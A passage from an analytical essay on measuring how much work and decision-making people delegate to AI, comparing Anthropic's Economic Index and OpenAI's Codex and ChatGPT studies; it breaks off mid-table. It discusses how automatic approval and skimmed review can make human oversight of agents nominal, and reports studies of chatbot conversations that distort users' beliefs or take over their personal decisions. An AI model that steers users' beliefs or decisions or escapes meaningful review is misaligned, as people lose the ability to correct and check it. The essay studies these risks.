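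However, hours measure the size of a job, not how much of it the user delegated. A ten-hour report counts as ten hours whether the user argued over every paragraph or left the AI to work alone. The estimate also describes what the user requested, which the AI may have failed to deliver. Anthropic's own classifier judged only 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful.

The agent's share of output tokens avoids classifiers altogether. Johnston and colleagues calculate it over 28 days:

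agent's share = Codex output tokens ÷ (Codex output tokens + ChatGPT output tokens)

This share of tokens can be calculated without interpreting conversations, so it can't change just because a company rewords a prompt or switches the model it uses to analyze the logs. Like any share of tokens, though, it depends on how it is averaged. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's.

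The formula counts all Codex use as agent work and all ChatGPT use as conversation, which is only roughly true. In a study of Claude Code use, Anthropic found that 14% of sessions were for planning or exploring, which is closer to consulting a colleague than handing over a job. Counting tool use instead wouldn't solve this problem. Johnston and colleagues call it "an imperfect proxy for agency", partly because some agentic work involves few tools.

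There is also evidence that more AI output doesn't have to mean less human involvement. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared work conversations by the typical wage of the occupation they matched. Conversations in the top third used about twice as many tokens as those in the bottom third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Measured by token volume alone, these users delegated the most, even though they also replied most often.

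Running time and the number of agents running at once are meant to measure how far the AI works without its user. Johnston and colleagues credit all of a turn's running time to the day it began, so an agent that runs from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. adds eight hours to the first day. The best argument for measuring running time is that an agent that works for hours has probably made many decisions that nobody watched. But running time also depends on the model's speed. If a new model does the same job in half the time, running time halves even though people have delegated just as much work. The total also includes gaps of up to 30 minutes, so 20 minutes spent waiting for the user's permission can apparently count as work. And Johnston and colleagues exclude turns that run without interaction as part of a batch script, which is probably where people are least involved.

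The measure of simultaneous agents is the highest number each user runs at once during a week. It is informative because nobody can closely follow five agents at the same time, so a user running five has to delegate the work and then review it. But the weekly peak is the same for a user who ran three agents together for one minute as for one who did so all week.

### Four cases on every measure

Suppose four people use AI, three of them through a chat app. The first has a letter translated with a single message. The second describes two job offers, asks which to accept, and takes the one the AI recommends. The third writes a report with the AI over 13 exchanges. The fourth tells an agent to rebuild a program and goes to bed. Each company applies its measures only to its own products, so no single log would receive all of these labels. The entries follow from the published definitions, except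 for the autonomy scores and the hours, which are guesses at what the classifiers would return.

| Measure | Translated letter | Job offers | Report over 13 exchanges | Program rebuilt overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pattern | Directive | Probably learning | Task iteration | Directive |
| Counts towards | Automation share | Augmentation share | Augmentation share | Automation share |
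| OpenAI's label | Doing | Asking | Mostly doing | Doing |
| AI autonomy score | 1 or 2 | 2 to 4 | About 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Skilled person's time | Half an hour | An hour | A day or two | Several weeks |
| Effect on agent's share of output tokens | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it | Raises it a lot |
| Running time | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | About 8 hours |
| Agents at once | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 1 |

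The letter and the program have the same pattern and the same OpenAI label, although the letter would take half an hour by hand and the program several weeks. Either kind of request could cause a five-point rise in the automation share. The two cases are easy to tell apart by their hours and tokens.

The measures split most evenly over a report for which the user read 12 AI drafts and objected to all of them. The report adds nothing to the automation share, while OpenAI's classifier would label nearly every message "doing." The AI may have written every word, but given the user's involvement, it would be strange to treat this as equivalent to handing the report over.

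The program is the clearest case of delegation, and nearly every measure reflects it. The exception is the number of agents, which is 1, the same as it would be for an agent that renamed a file in 40 seconds.

The job-offer request is the most troubling case for anyone who wants to detect a loss of human judgment. OpenAI's prompt lists advice on choosing a health plan as an example of asking, so this request almost certainly counts as asking too. Anthropic's classifier would probably label it learning, which falls under augmentation, along with a student's request to understand neural networks. The request produces few tokens and no running time. Yet the person may have let the AI choose where they will work for the next five years, which arguably hands over more than the other three cases combined. Whether following advice really transfers a decision is a separate question. The autonomy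 score is the only measure that might detect such a transfer, and even that score would be the same if the person had read the answer, disagreed, and taken the other job.

### The same blog post with 13 rounds or one prompt

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index gives an example of people making the same thing with very different degrees of delegation. Anthropic had introduced a classifier that labels the main output of each conversation, such as a document, an explanation or an app. It used these labels to compare how people produce the same kind of output in Claude Code and in chat and Cowork, with the latter two grouped together.

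The difference was most striking for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Anthropic says the underlying requests and tasks were similar, so classifying them by use would have put both groups in the same category.

The autonomy scores were also higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the difference was 0.53 points. Across all conversations, the difference was 0.37 points. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of this, or roughly 0.25 points, to people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. The remaining third, about 0.12 points, comes from people using the two kinds of product to make different things.

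Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Claude Code users choose better models far more often, which could have explained the difference in scores. Opus, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic therefore compared conversations that ran on the same model, and among those on Sonnet, a smaller model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

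That is plausible, but people choose which product they use. Someone who wants to hand over a blog post may open Claude Code for that reason, and a programmer who uses it all day may be comfortable with less supervision in any product. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the habits of the people who choose it. It's also hard to judge the size of a 0.37-point difference, since the step from 1 to 2 on the scale may not represent as much delegation as the step from 4 to 5. And because Cowork is itself an agent, a comparison with chat alone might well have shown a wider gap.

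A single prompt can also reflect a lot of human work. It might include a detailed outline, or refer to a folder of notes and saved style instructions. Codex users can store such instructions as "skills", which Johnston and colleagues describe as a way to avoid explaining the same procedure every time. A writer who spent a week perfecting a skill and now needs only one line per post will look like someone who gives little thought to what the AI writes.

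Still, the difference between 13 rounds and one is too large to dismiss, and it would not have shown up on several of the other measures. OpenAI's classifier would label both kinds of request as "doing", and a model's estimates of how long the posts would take to write by hand should be similar for both.

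## What the published figures show, 2025 to 2026

The automation share in Claude's chat app stayed between 41% and 49% from January to November 2025. OpenAI's figures for agents changed far more in the first half of 2026, so most of the published evidence that people are delegating more work comes from data on agents.

### The Anthropic Economic Index, edition by edition

Anthropic published six editions of the Index between February 2025 and June 2026. In the table, "missing" means the edition's main text gives no percentage.

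| Edition | Dates of the data | Product | Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | Over 4 million in the whole study | 43%, restated as 41% | 57%, restated as 56% |
| March 2025 | 11 days in February and March 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 1 million | Missing (about 43% implied) | 57% |
| September 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 1 million | 49% | 47% |
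| | August 2025 | API | 1 million | 77% | 12% |
| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max) | 1 million | 45% | 52% |
| | November 13–20, 2025 | API | 1 million | About 75% | Missing |
| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai | 1 million | Missing | Missing (slightly up) |
| | February 5–12, 2026 | API | 1 million | Missing (sharply down) | Missing (slightly up) |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, sampled continuously | Chat and Cowork, Claude Code, API | A slice of each day's use | Missing | Missing |

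The restated figures for the first edition are the ones to compare with later rows. The 47% for August 2025 comes from the January 2026 edition, in which Anthropic reports that the augmentation share was five points higher in November than in August.

The second edition covered the 11 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) found the overall balance between automation and augmentation unchanged, although learning conversations grew from about 23% to 28% of the total. No broad category of occupation had more automation than augmentation. Computer and mathematical work came close to an even split, while community and social service work was nearly 75% augmentation.

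The largest change in the series appeared in September 2025, when Anthropic reported that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months, mostly replacing task iteration and learning. The rise occurred across a wide range of occupations, which suggests it was not due only to people bringing different kinds of work. Anthropic could not rule out that different kinds of people had started using Claude.

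By November the directive share was back down to 32%. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the change, but that the underlying trend was still towards automation. It suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, had encouraged people to work more collaboratively. That may be right, but the fall could also reflect changes in the classifier. When Anthropic reclassified the August conversations with an older Claude model, the automation share came out at 45% instead of 49%. The fall from August to November was no larger, and Anthropic had changed the classifier's model again in that time. Without the August figure, the automation share rose from 41% to 45% over ten months, which is weak evidence of any trend.

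The evidence is less clear in the March 2026 edition. Anthropic found slightly more augmentation in the chat app, through small increases in learning and validation, which suggests a little less delegation. But the average AI autonomy score also rose between November and February, which suggests people were leaving a little more for Claude to decide. The mix of conversations also changed, as coursework fell from 19% to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter breaks in some countries and partly to an influx of casual users.

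Two comparisons between groups of users suggest that an influx of new users could by itself raise the automation share. In August 2025, people in countries with less Claude use per head were more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after Anthropic adjusted for differences in the type of work. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to work in a directive way, and more likely to iterate. Anthropic had previously guessed that experience would lead people to automate more. Neither comparison follows individuals over time, and the experienced group leaves out everyone who tried Claude and quit.

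API traffic was at first the clearest case of delegation. In August 2025, automation was more common than augmentation for nearly 98% of the tasks Anthropic found in this traffic, compared with 47% of those in the chat app. The API sample came from customers who made up about half of API use. By February 2026, automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply", according to Anthropic, while augmentation had risen only slightly, so the share of requests that fit neither category must have grown a lot.

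Claude Code may explain the decline. By February it accounted for a large part of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a programming job into many small requests. A classifier that sees only one of these requests may be unable to identify how the person and Claude are working together. If so, the decline reflects how Anthropic samples agents more than how people use them. Some kinds of automated work were clearly growing. The share of API traffic devoted to sales outreach at least doubled in three months, as did the share devoted to monitoring markets and proposing investments.

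The June 2026 edition replaced the overall automation share with a separate share for each of about 9,700 survey respondents, calculated from up to 20 of each person's sessions in chat, Cowork and Claude Code. People with higher shares thought AI could do more of their work and were more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They were about as likely as everyone else to say that they learned more with AI, although Anthropic points out that skills can erode even in people who feel they are learning. The people who delegate most may therefore not be the first to report any harm from it.

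### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

In OpenAI's first large study, Chatterji and colleagues found even less sign of growing delegation in chat. They classed 49% of consumer ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 as asking and 40% as doing, and asking was growing faster. On its face, this means people were increasingly consulting ChatGPT rather than giving it things to make.

Among messages about work, though, doing accounted for 56%. Work messages were a shrinking share of the total, so the overall doing share could fall even if delegation at work held steady or rose. For example, if doing stays at 56% of work messages and 28% of all others while work falls from half of all messages to 30%, the overall doing share drops from 42% to 36%.

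OpenAI has since published regular updates in its Signals series. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and that asking was still the largest category outside work. This comparison can't establish that doing has become more common over time, although the title suggests a change and OpenAI describes "a clear shift". Chatterji and colleagues had already found this difference between work and non-work use a year earlier.

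The bigger limitation is that the series, the longest public record of how people use ChatGPT, excludes Codex, the product OpenAI built for delegating work. It also excludes the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and schools. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that the data understate use at work because of these exclusions. OpenAI has extended the breakdown into asking, doing and expressing to messages from September 2026, but still excludes Codex and enterprise use.

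### Three populations in the Codex study

Johnston and colleagues filled part of that gap in June 2026. They compared OpenAI's own staff, users on business and enterprise plans, and individuals on personal plans, including free ones. The number of people using Codex each week had grown more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. The populations differed enormously, however, as these figures for the weeks before June 11 illustrate:

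| | OpenAI staff | Organizations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Nearly all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved skill | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

If under 1% of users in the individual column produce 16.5% of the tokens, the average Codex user in that group must generate at least 16 times as many tokens as the average individual user. Agents therefore look marginal among ordinary customers when measured by share of users, but already important when measured by share of tokens.

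Use of agents is also uneven inside organizations. Among legal staff at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens but only 1.9% of the average person's, because a few people had moved a lot of work to agents while most had moved none.

Individual users also started asking for bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of the sampled Codex users made at least one request that a classifier estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. Johnston and colleagues describe the increase since the start of the year as nearly tenfold. The share who made a request of at least one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2% between December and May. These figures come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, so they don't cover organizations or people who opted out.

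Part of that increase could come from people using Codex more often. Suppose one request in a hundred is an eight-hour job. Someone who sends two requests a month has about a 2% chance of sending at least one such job, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance, even though the typical request is no larger. But requests per user would have had to grow about fifteenfold to explain the whole increase. It seems more likely that people began to hand over larger jobs, perhaps because the models had become able to finish them.

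The first request in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. People apparently hand over the main job and then ask for smaller corrections, which is some evidence that they still check the agent's work.

OpenAI's staff provide the best view of how fast this can happen. In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of its engineers' AI use, while its legal and recruiting teams barely used the tool. Codex's share of those two teams' AI use reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging all staff to adopt Codex at the time. A statistic published twice a year could miss most of a change this fast.

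Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens also rose 13-fold for the median member of OpenAI's legal staff and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. Agents use more tokens than chat does, so the 13-fold rise doesn't mean the models did 13 times as much legal work. On June 11, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently had agents running for a total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop.

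Few workplaces resemble OpenAI, whose staff know the models unusually well and can use them without limits, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. They present the company as an example of what agent use may look like once the obstacles to adoption are small. Other firms might reach similar use several months later, but liabilities, confidentiality rules and older computer systems could delay a law firm or hospital for years.

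*Enterprise signals*, which covers OpenAI's enterprise customers in June 2026, gives a very similar share for Codex, 64% of output tokens. The match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation, since OpenAI drew both figures from its own records. Since February, the number of enterprise employees using Codex each week had grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and fivefold in engineering. The legal figure is so high mainly because few lawyers used Codex in February.

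Companies use these tools unevenly. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers afresh each month by output tokens per active user, so the top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January. Firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle in January, and 8.3 times as many in June. The gap implies that an average across all companies describes few of them well. Most of what people gave to agents was also technical. Coding and operating computer systems or agents made up nearly three quarters of agentic messages, while the most common use of ChatGPT was writing.

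### How chat can look steady while delegation grows

The chat and agent figures don't contradict each other. An invented example shows how the automation share can fall in chat while it rises overall:

| | Units of use | Automation share | Automated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First period** | | | |
| Chat | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| Agents | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Both | 110 | 49% | 54 |
| **Second period** | | | |
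| Chat | 120 | 42% | 50.4 |
| Agents | 120 | 90% | 108 |
| Both | 240 | 66% | 158.4 |

The overall share is an average of the two products, weighted by how much people use each:

overall share = (chat units × chat share + agent units × agent share) ÷ all units

In the second period, chat users automate a slightly smaller share of what they do, and agent users automate the same share as before. The overall automated share still rises by 17 percentage points, because agents grew from 9% of all use to half. If we separate the two effects, using the average of both periods as weights, the decline within chat lowers the overall share by about 2 points and the move to agents raises it by about 19. An analyst who saw only the chat row would report that people had become slightly more collaborative.

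Growing delegation can itself cause the decline in chat's automation share. Suppose people give a chatbot 100 jobs, 45 of them automated, and then move ten of the automated jobs to an agent. Chat then has 35 automated jobs out of 90, so its automation share falls from 45% to 39%, although the ten jobs are still automated. Something like this may have happened with programming. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic found that the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude.ai and rose by 14% in API traffic. It describes coding as moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows.

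The example assumes an automation share of 90% for agents. Anthropic found a lower share in an early study of 500,000 coding interactions, excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, where it classed 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation and 21% as augmentation. With 79% for agents in both periods, the overall share in the example would rise from 48% to about 60%, so the conclusion still holds. It would fail if people became much more involved as agents spread to new users and new kinds of work. The overall share would stay at 49% if the automation share for agents fell from 90% to 56%. That remains possible because API automation fell sharply in early 2026, although Anthropic's sampling may explain the fall.

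Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers for Claude, because Anthropic's samples of a million chat conversations and a million API records don't show each product's total traffic. The result depends on those totals, which are the weights in the calculation.

### Users, conversations, tokens or hours

The example also leaves open what a "unit of use" is. Consider an invented office of 100 people who all use a chatbot, ten of whom also use agents. In one week, they have 1,000 chats and give agents 50 jobs. A chat produces 500 tokens and saves ten minutes of skilled human work, while an agent job produces 50,000 tokens and replaces four hours. The agents' share of AI use in this office could be any of these:

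| Unit | Agents' share |
|---|---|
| Users | 10% |
| Conversations and jobs | 5% |
| Output tokens | 83% |
| Hours of equivalent human work | 55% |

All four percentages are correct. The first measures how many people have changed their habits, and the last how much work has moved. Measuring by running time would give a different figure again.

The choice of unit can also change whether a trend appears to rise or fall. Suppose the office later gives its agents 25 jobs a week instead of 50, each twice as long and using twice as many tokens. Agents now account for about 2% of conversations and jobs, down from 5%, so agent use seems to have halved. Yet their shares of tokens and hours haven't changed, and people are arguably delegating more than before, because they hand over bigger jobs with fewer chances to step in.

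Anthropic measures its automation share by conversation in the chat app and by single request in the API samples. An afternoon of chat can therefore count as one record, while an afternoon of work by Claude Code can count as dozens. Combining the two samples would not give a meaningful overall share, even if Anthropic published the total traffic for each.

OpenAI's preferred unit, the output token, avoids that problem but gives too much weight to whoever runs the longest jobs. Hours of equivalent human work come closest to measuring how much people have handed over, although they are a model's estimates. For judging whether people are coming to depend on AI, the hours are most useful alongside the number of users. In the invented office, the fact that 90 of the 100 people have never given agents any work matters as much as the fact that agents do over half of the AI-assisted work.

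## Handing over a task and handing over a decision

Handing over a decision changes who settles the outcome, regardless of who does the work leading up to it. A minister who signs a regulation that civil servants drafted has delegated the work but kept the decision, provided she might have refused to sign. The person in the earlier example who took the job an AI recommended delegated hardly any work but perhaps the whole decision.

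Researchers who study agents usually use "delegation" to mean handing over work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for instance, defines it as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". Ordinary users seem to distinguish between handing over work and handing over decisions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should carry out and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

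A person keeps a decision if they understand the options well enough to compare them and can refuse what the AI proposes. Occasional refusals are the best outward sign that the person is still deciding, though a careful person might agree with a good adviser every time. Suppose a careful reader would disagree with one proposal in 20. The chance of agreeing with 20 in a row is about 36%, so a short run of approvals proves little. The chance of agreeing with 100 in a row is about 0.6%, so someone who has approved that many either has an unusually good AI or isn't reading carefully.

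### A loan officer in four stages

Imagine a loan officer at a small bank who handles 100 applications a week.

1. She gives each file to a chatbot and asks it to explain the applicant's accounts. Then she decides.
2. An agent reads each file, compares it with the bank's lending policy and drafts a recommendation to lend or decline. She spends 15 minutes on each draft in the bank's own loan software, edits 60 of them, and reverses the recommendation in eight.
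3. The agent and its instructions stay the same, but she has come to trust it. She opens each proposal and clicks "approve" about ten seconds later.
4. She sets a rule in the loan software that approves whatever the agent proposes, and stops opening the files.

The table gives what the published measures would probably record. The autonomy scores and the skilled person's time are again guesses.

| Measure | 1. AI explains | 2. She edits | 3. She always approves | 4. Automatic approval |
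|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pattern | Learning | Directive | Directive | Directive |
| Counts towards | Augmentation share | Automation share | Automation share | Automation share |
| OpenAI's label | Asking | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| AI autonomy score | About 2 | About 3 | About 3 | About 3 |
| Skilled person's time per file | 20 minutes | An hour | An hour | An hour |
| Output tokens per week | 100,000 | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
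| Agent's share of output tokens | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent's running time per week | Not counted | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Agents at once | Not counted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Recommendations she reverses (unpublished)* | *None made* | *8* | *0* | *0* |

Nearly every published measure rises sharply when the loan officer moves from the chatbot to the agent, although she still decides every loan. The measures then stay flat as she goes from deciding 100 loans a week to deciding none. The agent still gets the same kind of files with the same instructions and writes the same amount of text, so there is no reason for its token count or autonomy score to change.

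Other arrangements would make the change easier to see in usage data. If she made her edits by discussing them with the agent, stage 2 would count as task iteration, and the automation share would rise when she later stopped. If the approval button were part of the AI product, its log would include every click, and stage 4 would appear as a switch to automatic approval. So a developer's chance of noticing the change depends on where the customer exercises judgment, and a bank would probably want to do that in its own systems.

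She lost most of her control when she stopped reading, before the automatic rule took her out of the loop. The rule removes only the chance that an odd name or figure catches her eye in those ten seconds.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues against calling even the last stage a transfer. On this view, an agent only carries out delegated human agency, because people set its objective, permissions and limits. If it exceeds those limits, that shows a human design failure, "not a transfer of agency". This seems right about responsibility, since the bank still has to answer for its loans. It's less convincing about who decides, which depends on the content of the rule. If the officer's rule were to lend whenever repayments are below a third of income, she would have decided those cases in advance and could explain each one to the applicant. If her rule were to accept whatever the agent proposes,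 she would still be responsible for the decisions, but she wouldn't have made them and might be unable to explain them.

### Consequential work in chat

The evidence closest to this distinction in ordinary chat comes from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, wrote a set of questions that Anthropic ran on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. One question rated each task by how hard it would be to undo, who would see the result, and how much damage an error could do.

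Among conversations with a task to rate, 56% involved tasks rated "consequential" (44%) or "high-stakes" (12%). But 34% of conversations had no such task, so the share of all conversations was about 37%. Anthropic's summary omits this qualification and reports that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks. The threshold for "consequential" is also fairly low. The prompt's examples include a client email that needs careful wording, and the lab's worked examples include a student's presentation on the Rohingya crisis. High-stakes tasks, such as regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability, made up about 8% of all conversations. They were most common in legal and financial guidance, at about 24%.

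People bring important matters to Claude, but it is harder to tell whether they also let it decide. The lab classed 72% of conversations as "human leads, AI assists" and only 18.2% as ones in which the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly keep ownership of their work, and according to Anthropic's summary, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations.

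The classifier's instructions support a weaker claim. They define the 72% category as "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task", and a person can provide a lot of input without deciding anything. A patient who answers ten questions about a pain and then takes whatever remedy Claude suggests has provided plenty of input but left the decision to Claude. The results by topic fit this interpretation. The AI worked with little or no human input in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. If the scale measured who decides, 4.9% would be surprisingly low for a subject in which people are used to following expert advice.

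Users' responses to Claude's output are more informative. At every level of stakes, users most often adapted the output substantially. Unmodified use fell from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones, while the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. This is decent evidence that people pay more attention when more depends on the answer. Outright rejection stayed at 1% to 2% at every level, but this counts only users who visibly disengaged, so it misses anyone who left without comment and ignored the advice.

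The share of users who adapted the output fell from 60% on consequential tasks to 52% on high-stakes tasks, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as users scrutinizing the output before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that this shift might weaken human oversight where it matters most. The first interpretation seems fairer to me, because a person who doesn't understand a proposal can't sensibly refuse it. But the figures don't show that anyone who asked for an explanation then refused a proposal.

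### Conversations that distort judgment

A person can also nominally make a decision while the AI supplies the beliefs or values behind it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study is partly an attempt to find a measurable, individual counterpart to that paper's argument about whole societies.

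Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for three kinds of risk:

- reality distortion, when a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs
- value judgment distortion, when the user delegates moral judgments to the AI
- action distortion, when the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on personal values.

In one pattern of action distortion, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send each one. They kept coming back to ask what to say next, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

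Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in some areas of life, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with under 1% in software development. Because software made up about 40% of all use, an average over all conversations understates the problem in the areas where people make personal decisions.

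These ratings measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or did next. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent. They found actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They consider this a likely lower bound, since people who regret following advice often don't return to tell the chatbot.

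The study includes a trend over time in something close to the transfer of decisions, which is rare in this field. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This is suggestive at best, because the people who give feedback may have changed during that time. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints to find the problem would probably miss it.

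Privacy limits the study to single conversations. This matters most for action distortion, because its severe form involves handing over many decisions across different areas of life, possibly each in a new chat.

Sharma and colleagues also count deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with the person's own values. That's reasonable for studying individual harm, but it leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The loan officer and every other loan officer in the country might be content with every decision their agents make. None of them would be disempowered in this sense, but people would still have stopped deciding who gets credit.

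### Approvals and interruptions with agents

Agents can leave better evidence than chat does, because many need permission before they act. By default, Claude Code users approve each action, but they can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and that the rate was over 40% by 750 sessions.

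More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to intervene midway, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The explanation is plausible, and it counts against treating automatic approval as proof that people have stopped paying attention. But the experienced users are an unusual group. The approval data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged nearly five a day. From the start, such people may have been more willing than most to let an agent run.

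Some interruptions are not oversight. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

Claude Code also stops on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops return some decisions to the user, but only those the model identifies as worth asking about. For example, if a loan agent never flagged a doubtful applicant, the loan officer would have no decisions to make.

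Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It makes sense to correct an agent less if it makes fewer mistakes. But the success rate comes from Claude's own classifications, so it isn't a fully independent check on whether staff were right to intervene less.

Anthropic had Claude judge whether a human was involved in nearly a million individual agent actions in its API traffic, such as editing a file or sending an email. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, ranging from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex. Anthropic calls these estimates an upper bound because its manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But API logs don't show review that happens later in the customer's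 own systems, such as the loan officer's 15 minutes of editing, and they wouldn't show the rule that replaced that editing either.

### More output than anyone can read

By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). That figure covers only agents that employees direct, not groups of agents that run fully on their own, as 华尔街见闻 notes in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

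Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents produce. For non-technical staff the answer was about half the work week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
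| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The estimates assume 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is about right for a newspaper but far too fast for checking a contract. However, they also count all of the output, and a sensible manager doesn't ask to see all of a subordinate's working notes. So the table can't be used to measure how much necessary review people skip. It does show that engineers can't review everything, because reading it all would take more than the 168 hours in a week, and that accountants who tried would have no time for anything else.

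Selective review may simply be good management. A head of department doesn't read every email her staff send. She learns who is reliable, checks what could do real damage, and relies on complaints and audits for the rest. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic similarly opposes requiring people to approve every action. It argues that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene.

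How employees now spend their time gives some support for this. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Agents also spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for human input, which would be odd if people were no longer involved. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as human-written code.

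The same facts are compatible with oversight that is mostly nominal. An agent that waits an hour for an employee to leave a meeting may then get five seconds of attention. The equal rates of deletion are reassuring only if someone would have noticed bad code, since people don't revert faults they haven't found. One employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, which doesn't encourage careful reading. Selective review also depends on choosing the right things to review. An engineer quoted by Hochstein, who writes about software failures, compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein takes this as a sign that agents are poor judges of when they need someone's attention.

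I find the management reading more persuasive for software than for the other departments. Programmers can run code, test it and compare versions before release, so they can catch many faults without reading every line. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may require much more effort. A bad loan, for example, may look fine for two years. In that kind of work, a person who doesn't read the file has few other ways to discover the agent's mistakes.

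### Measures that would separate real from nominal oversight

Four measures would help to tell the two readings apart. Here they are for the last three stages of the loan example, assuming that the bank waits three days before it carries out a decision:

| Measure | 2. She edits | 3. She always approves | 4. Automatic approval | In the developer's logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 0% | 0% | Only refusals made in the AI product |
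| Recommendations edited before use | 60% | 0% | 0% | Only edits made in the AI product |
| Review time per hour of agent work | 3 hours | 2 minutes | None | An upper limit, if she approves in the product |
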